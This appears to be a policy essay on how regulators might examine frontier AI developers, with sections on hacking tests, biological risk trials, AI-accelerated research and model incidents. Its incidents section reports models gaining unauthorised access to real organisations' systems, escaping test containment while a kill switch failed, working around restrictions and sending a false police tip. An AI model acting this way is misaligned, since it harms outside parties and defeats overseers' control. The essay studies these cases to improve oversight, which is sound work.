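Examiners have better evidence on hacking than on most other dangers because they can see whether a model gets into a practice network. But they have trouble examining the right model in time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began these evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. Eleven months later, one of its models broke into real companies' systems during such an exercise, apparently without anyone noticing at the time.

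A yearly plan also works poorly when developers compete. Suppose one company's model acquires a dangerous hacking ability and its nearest rival is four months behind. If the rival's yearly examination falls on a random date, it has a two-in-three chance of coming after the rival has caught up.

A required minimum test would help most here. A developer would run each new model against a standard set of practice networks before letting its staff use it, and send examiners the score within days. A high score would put the model on the examiners' list, so they would no longer have to guess which model to examine. They would also need some assurance that the score was genuine. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a possible method. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities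 weren't misleading. Because those answers came from the company, an examiner should still repeat part of the test.

A high score at one developer could then start a horizontal review of all the others. Such comparisons are already technically possible. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among past partners in its risk assessment pilots, and it gives technical help to the EU AI Office. Anthropic has run the same misconduct simulations on models from six developers. However, a competitor is poorly placed to judge its rivals, and METR depends on companies' consent. An agency would need the power to include unwilling developers.

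### Biological misuse

The state laws name biological weapons, and most officials would readily include them in an examination plan. But an examiner may not be able to tell whether test results are alarming. Researchers can't ethically let volunteers build a pathogen the way they can let a model attack a practice network, so they use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. They then have to judge what success on the substitute implies.

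Developers struggle with this judgement too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse as a precaution, without having determined whether the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold.

More recent evidence on chemical weapons is just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that two Claude models had, in some test settings, knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways". An examiner would have to decide whether the help was trivial or would save a determined person months of work. A bank examiner or a cybersecurity specialist couldn't judge that, and even a chemist might be unsure.

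Small trials make matters worse. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with access to a model. Eight people succeed with the model and five without it. If the model made no difference and 13 people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more, in either direction, about half the time. The trial is therefore almost no evidence that the model helps, and poor evidence that the model is safe. If the true success rates were 40% with the model and 25% without it, a trial would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer that releases several models a year is unlikely to run a trial that large for each one.

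A required test would be of limited use unless the agency decided in advance how to treat an unclear result. It could require safeguards whenever a trial failed to rule out a substantial increase in success at the laboratory task. The developer would then have to run a larger trial or accept the safeguards. This rule would place unnecessary restrictions on some harmless models, and biologists doing legitimate work would complain with good reason. Requiring safeguards only when a trial showed a substantial increase seems worse, because a developer could pass by running a trial too small to detect one. Under either rule, examiners would need access to biologists to judge whether the laboratory task resembled the hard parts of building a weapon.

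### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas. The legal stage is the weakest for risks from this use. None of this work injures anyone, so it fits poorly under laws that define risk by the harm a model could do. The EU AI Act covers risks from developing a model, although lawyers dispute how far it applies before release. California and New York require companies to report on catastrophic risk from in-house use, so a company could treat faster research as an ordinary productivity gain and report nothing.

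Faster research makes every other risk harder to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled again, a 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons would become 1.8 months, and horizons would grow tenfold during the average wait of six months for a yearly examination.

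METR had this access because Anthropic granted it. In return, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published assessment. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. These terms are reasonable for a voluntary review, but readers can't check METR's reasoning, and Anthropic could refuse another review. An examiner with a legal right to the same evidence could act on it without publishing it.

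Even an examiner who had seen all the evidence might struggle to say whether AI had doubled the pace of research or increased it by less. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together.

In-house use can also reveal dangers that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An official whose oversight began at public release would not have seen any of this as it happened.

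OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, went further and argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.) The company admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Still, an examiner could read them months before release.

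These are OpenAI's own rules, and it can change them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out what the company does to meet its legal duties. It is separate from the older Preparedness Framework, which may go beyond the law. If a stricter promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California's attorney general may be unable to enforce it under SB 53.

Once the law covered in-house use, resident examiners would probably be the best remedy. They would work at the developer full time, attend the review that lets staff start using a model, and see which models its researchers used every day. They could therefore examine a model that lasted only three months, which yearly visits could miss. Matching the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at the biggest banks in 2014 would take 75 to 100 people for five developers, around twice the staff of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Two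 residents at each developer, with specialists on call, would be more realistic. The agency would have to rotate them regularly, because evidence suggests that inspectors who keep returning to the same plant miss more.

### Models acting outside their limits

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. The first disclosure to draw wide attention came on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

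Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside supplier. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

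| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it came to light | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR |
| Three other Claude models did so in separate incidents | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's automated monitor |

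In the slowest case, the delay was about seven months. An examiner who had checked Anthropic's test procedures during those months would have read that the exercises had no internet access, and might have moved on. The examiner would have learned more by asking for network records showing that no test machine had reached the internet. The question stage is therefore the weakest for this risk.

A random sample of transcripts would not have been enough either. An examiner would have had to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the six. In September, Anthropic also explained that the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to include the January incident.

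Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as serious. A person who read one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all, so examiners, like Anthropic, will have to rely on automated searches. They could check a developer's search by running another company's model over part of the same material, or by testing whether the developer's search finds incidents they already know about.

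Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By September, after a longer analysis, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An examiner who ended the review in July would have recorded little more than a badly configured network. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

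Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases, in which models worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, sometimes on sites run by US government agencies. It reports minimal real-world impact. One model sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

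Most of these cases were found in the review that began in July. The operator of one affected web service also contacted Anthropic. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not state how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, an examiner couldn't tell whether the behaviour was a rare accident or a regular pattern. The review was still under way in October and had yet to cover much of Anthropic's in-house use of Claude.

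No regulator is publicly known to have discovered any of these incidents. The nearest exception is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but does not regulate them, which reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Regulators may know of unpublished cases.

The public record is more encouraging about detecting problems than about correcting them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitors were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff had to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 20 September, a research model still gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026)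 that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found further weaknesses. By November, OpenAI said that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company could now detect an escape within minutes, but its first round of repairs had not prevented another.

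Anthropic also made only partial progress. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person. However, in a simulation based on the earlier incidents, two newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The assumption that developers always correct an escalated problem therefore looks too optimistic. If they correct it 70% of the time, the 5.4% in the example falls to 3.8%.

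A well-designed incident trigger, under which a defined event automatically starts an examination, would help most with this risk. The state laws' definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow, because none of these cases is known to have caused death or injury. The trigger should instead cover any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system, even if it did no damage. An incident at one developer should also prompt checks at the others. Anthropic searched voluntarily and found its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement. An agency could require every frontier developer to make a similar search within, say, two weeks of the first report.

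Reporting deadlines don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. A 72-hour limit that starts when a company discovers an incident would have allowed the January case to go unreported until August. The rule would therefore also need to require companies to monitor for incidents and search old records. Such a limit could also discourage companies from looking hard, since finding an incident would bring in the examiners. Not fining developers for incidents they report promptly would make them less reluctant to look. A follow-up report after two or three months would catch changes of interpretation like Anthropic's.

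### Material that regulators hesitate to hold

An examiner may need records that would be dangerous if they leaked, such as a list of unrepaired software flaws that a model has found or the transcripts of a biological test. If the agency copies these records, it also becomes a target for theft.

US bank regulators have already had this problem. In 2025, the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information in its systems (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, the three federal bank agencies issued a joint statement on handling such information. Their new procedures include, for example, reviewing it on site instead of transferring it to agency systems (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). The agencies also promised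 to tell affected banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them.

Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives two examples of highly sensitive information: network diagrams and the detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a bank's systems. The agencies will rely on a bank's managers to identify such material, and can then decide whether it needs extra protection. The agencies' statement also applies to community banks, according to the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026).

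Banks understandably want to keep these files. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a paper from a securities industry trade association, argues that once data leaves a firm, the firm can see little of how others copy, share, protect or destroy it. The argument is at least as strong for a frontier developer, because a stolen, detailed record of a successful weapons test could endanger people everywhere, while a stolen network diagram endangers mainly one bank and its customers.

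But on-site review makes an examiner's work harder. Specialists have to travel to each developer, and they can't easily compare results across companies, which is the purpose of a horizontal review. The bank agencies reserve access "at all times during an examination", but if doubts arise six months later, the examiner has to go back, and the file may be missing or changed.

An AI agency could reduce these drawbacks while leaving the files with the developer. The developer would keep each original for a fixed period, and the agency would store only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. To compare companies, the agency could record each model's score on a standard test but not how the model achieved it. A thief would learn much less from the scores than from transcripts, though the scores would still show whose model was most worth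 stealing. Developers might also label too much material as highly sensitive to slow an examination, so the agency should make the final decision on what its examiners may copy.

Officials may also avoid asking for a dangerous file because they don't want to be responsible for it. A law that lets them read it at the developer's office removes that reason, but the agency still has to send somebody who can understand the file.
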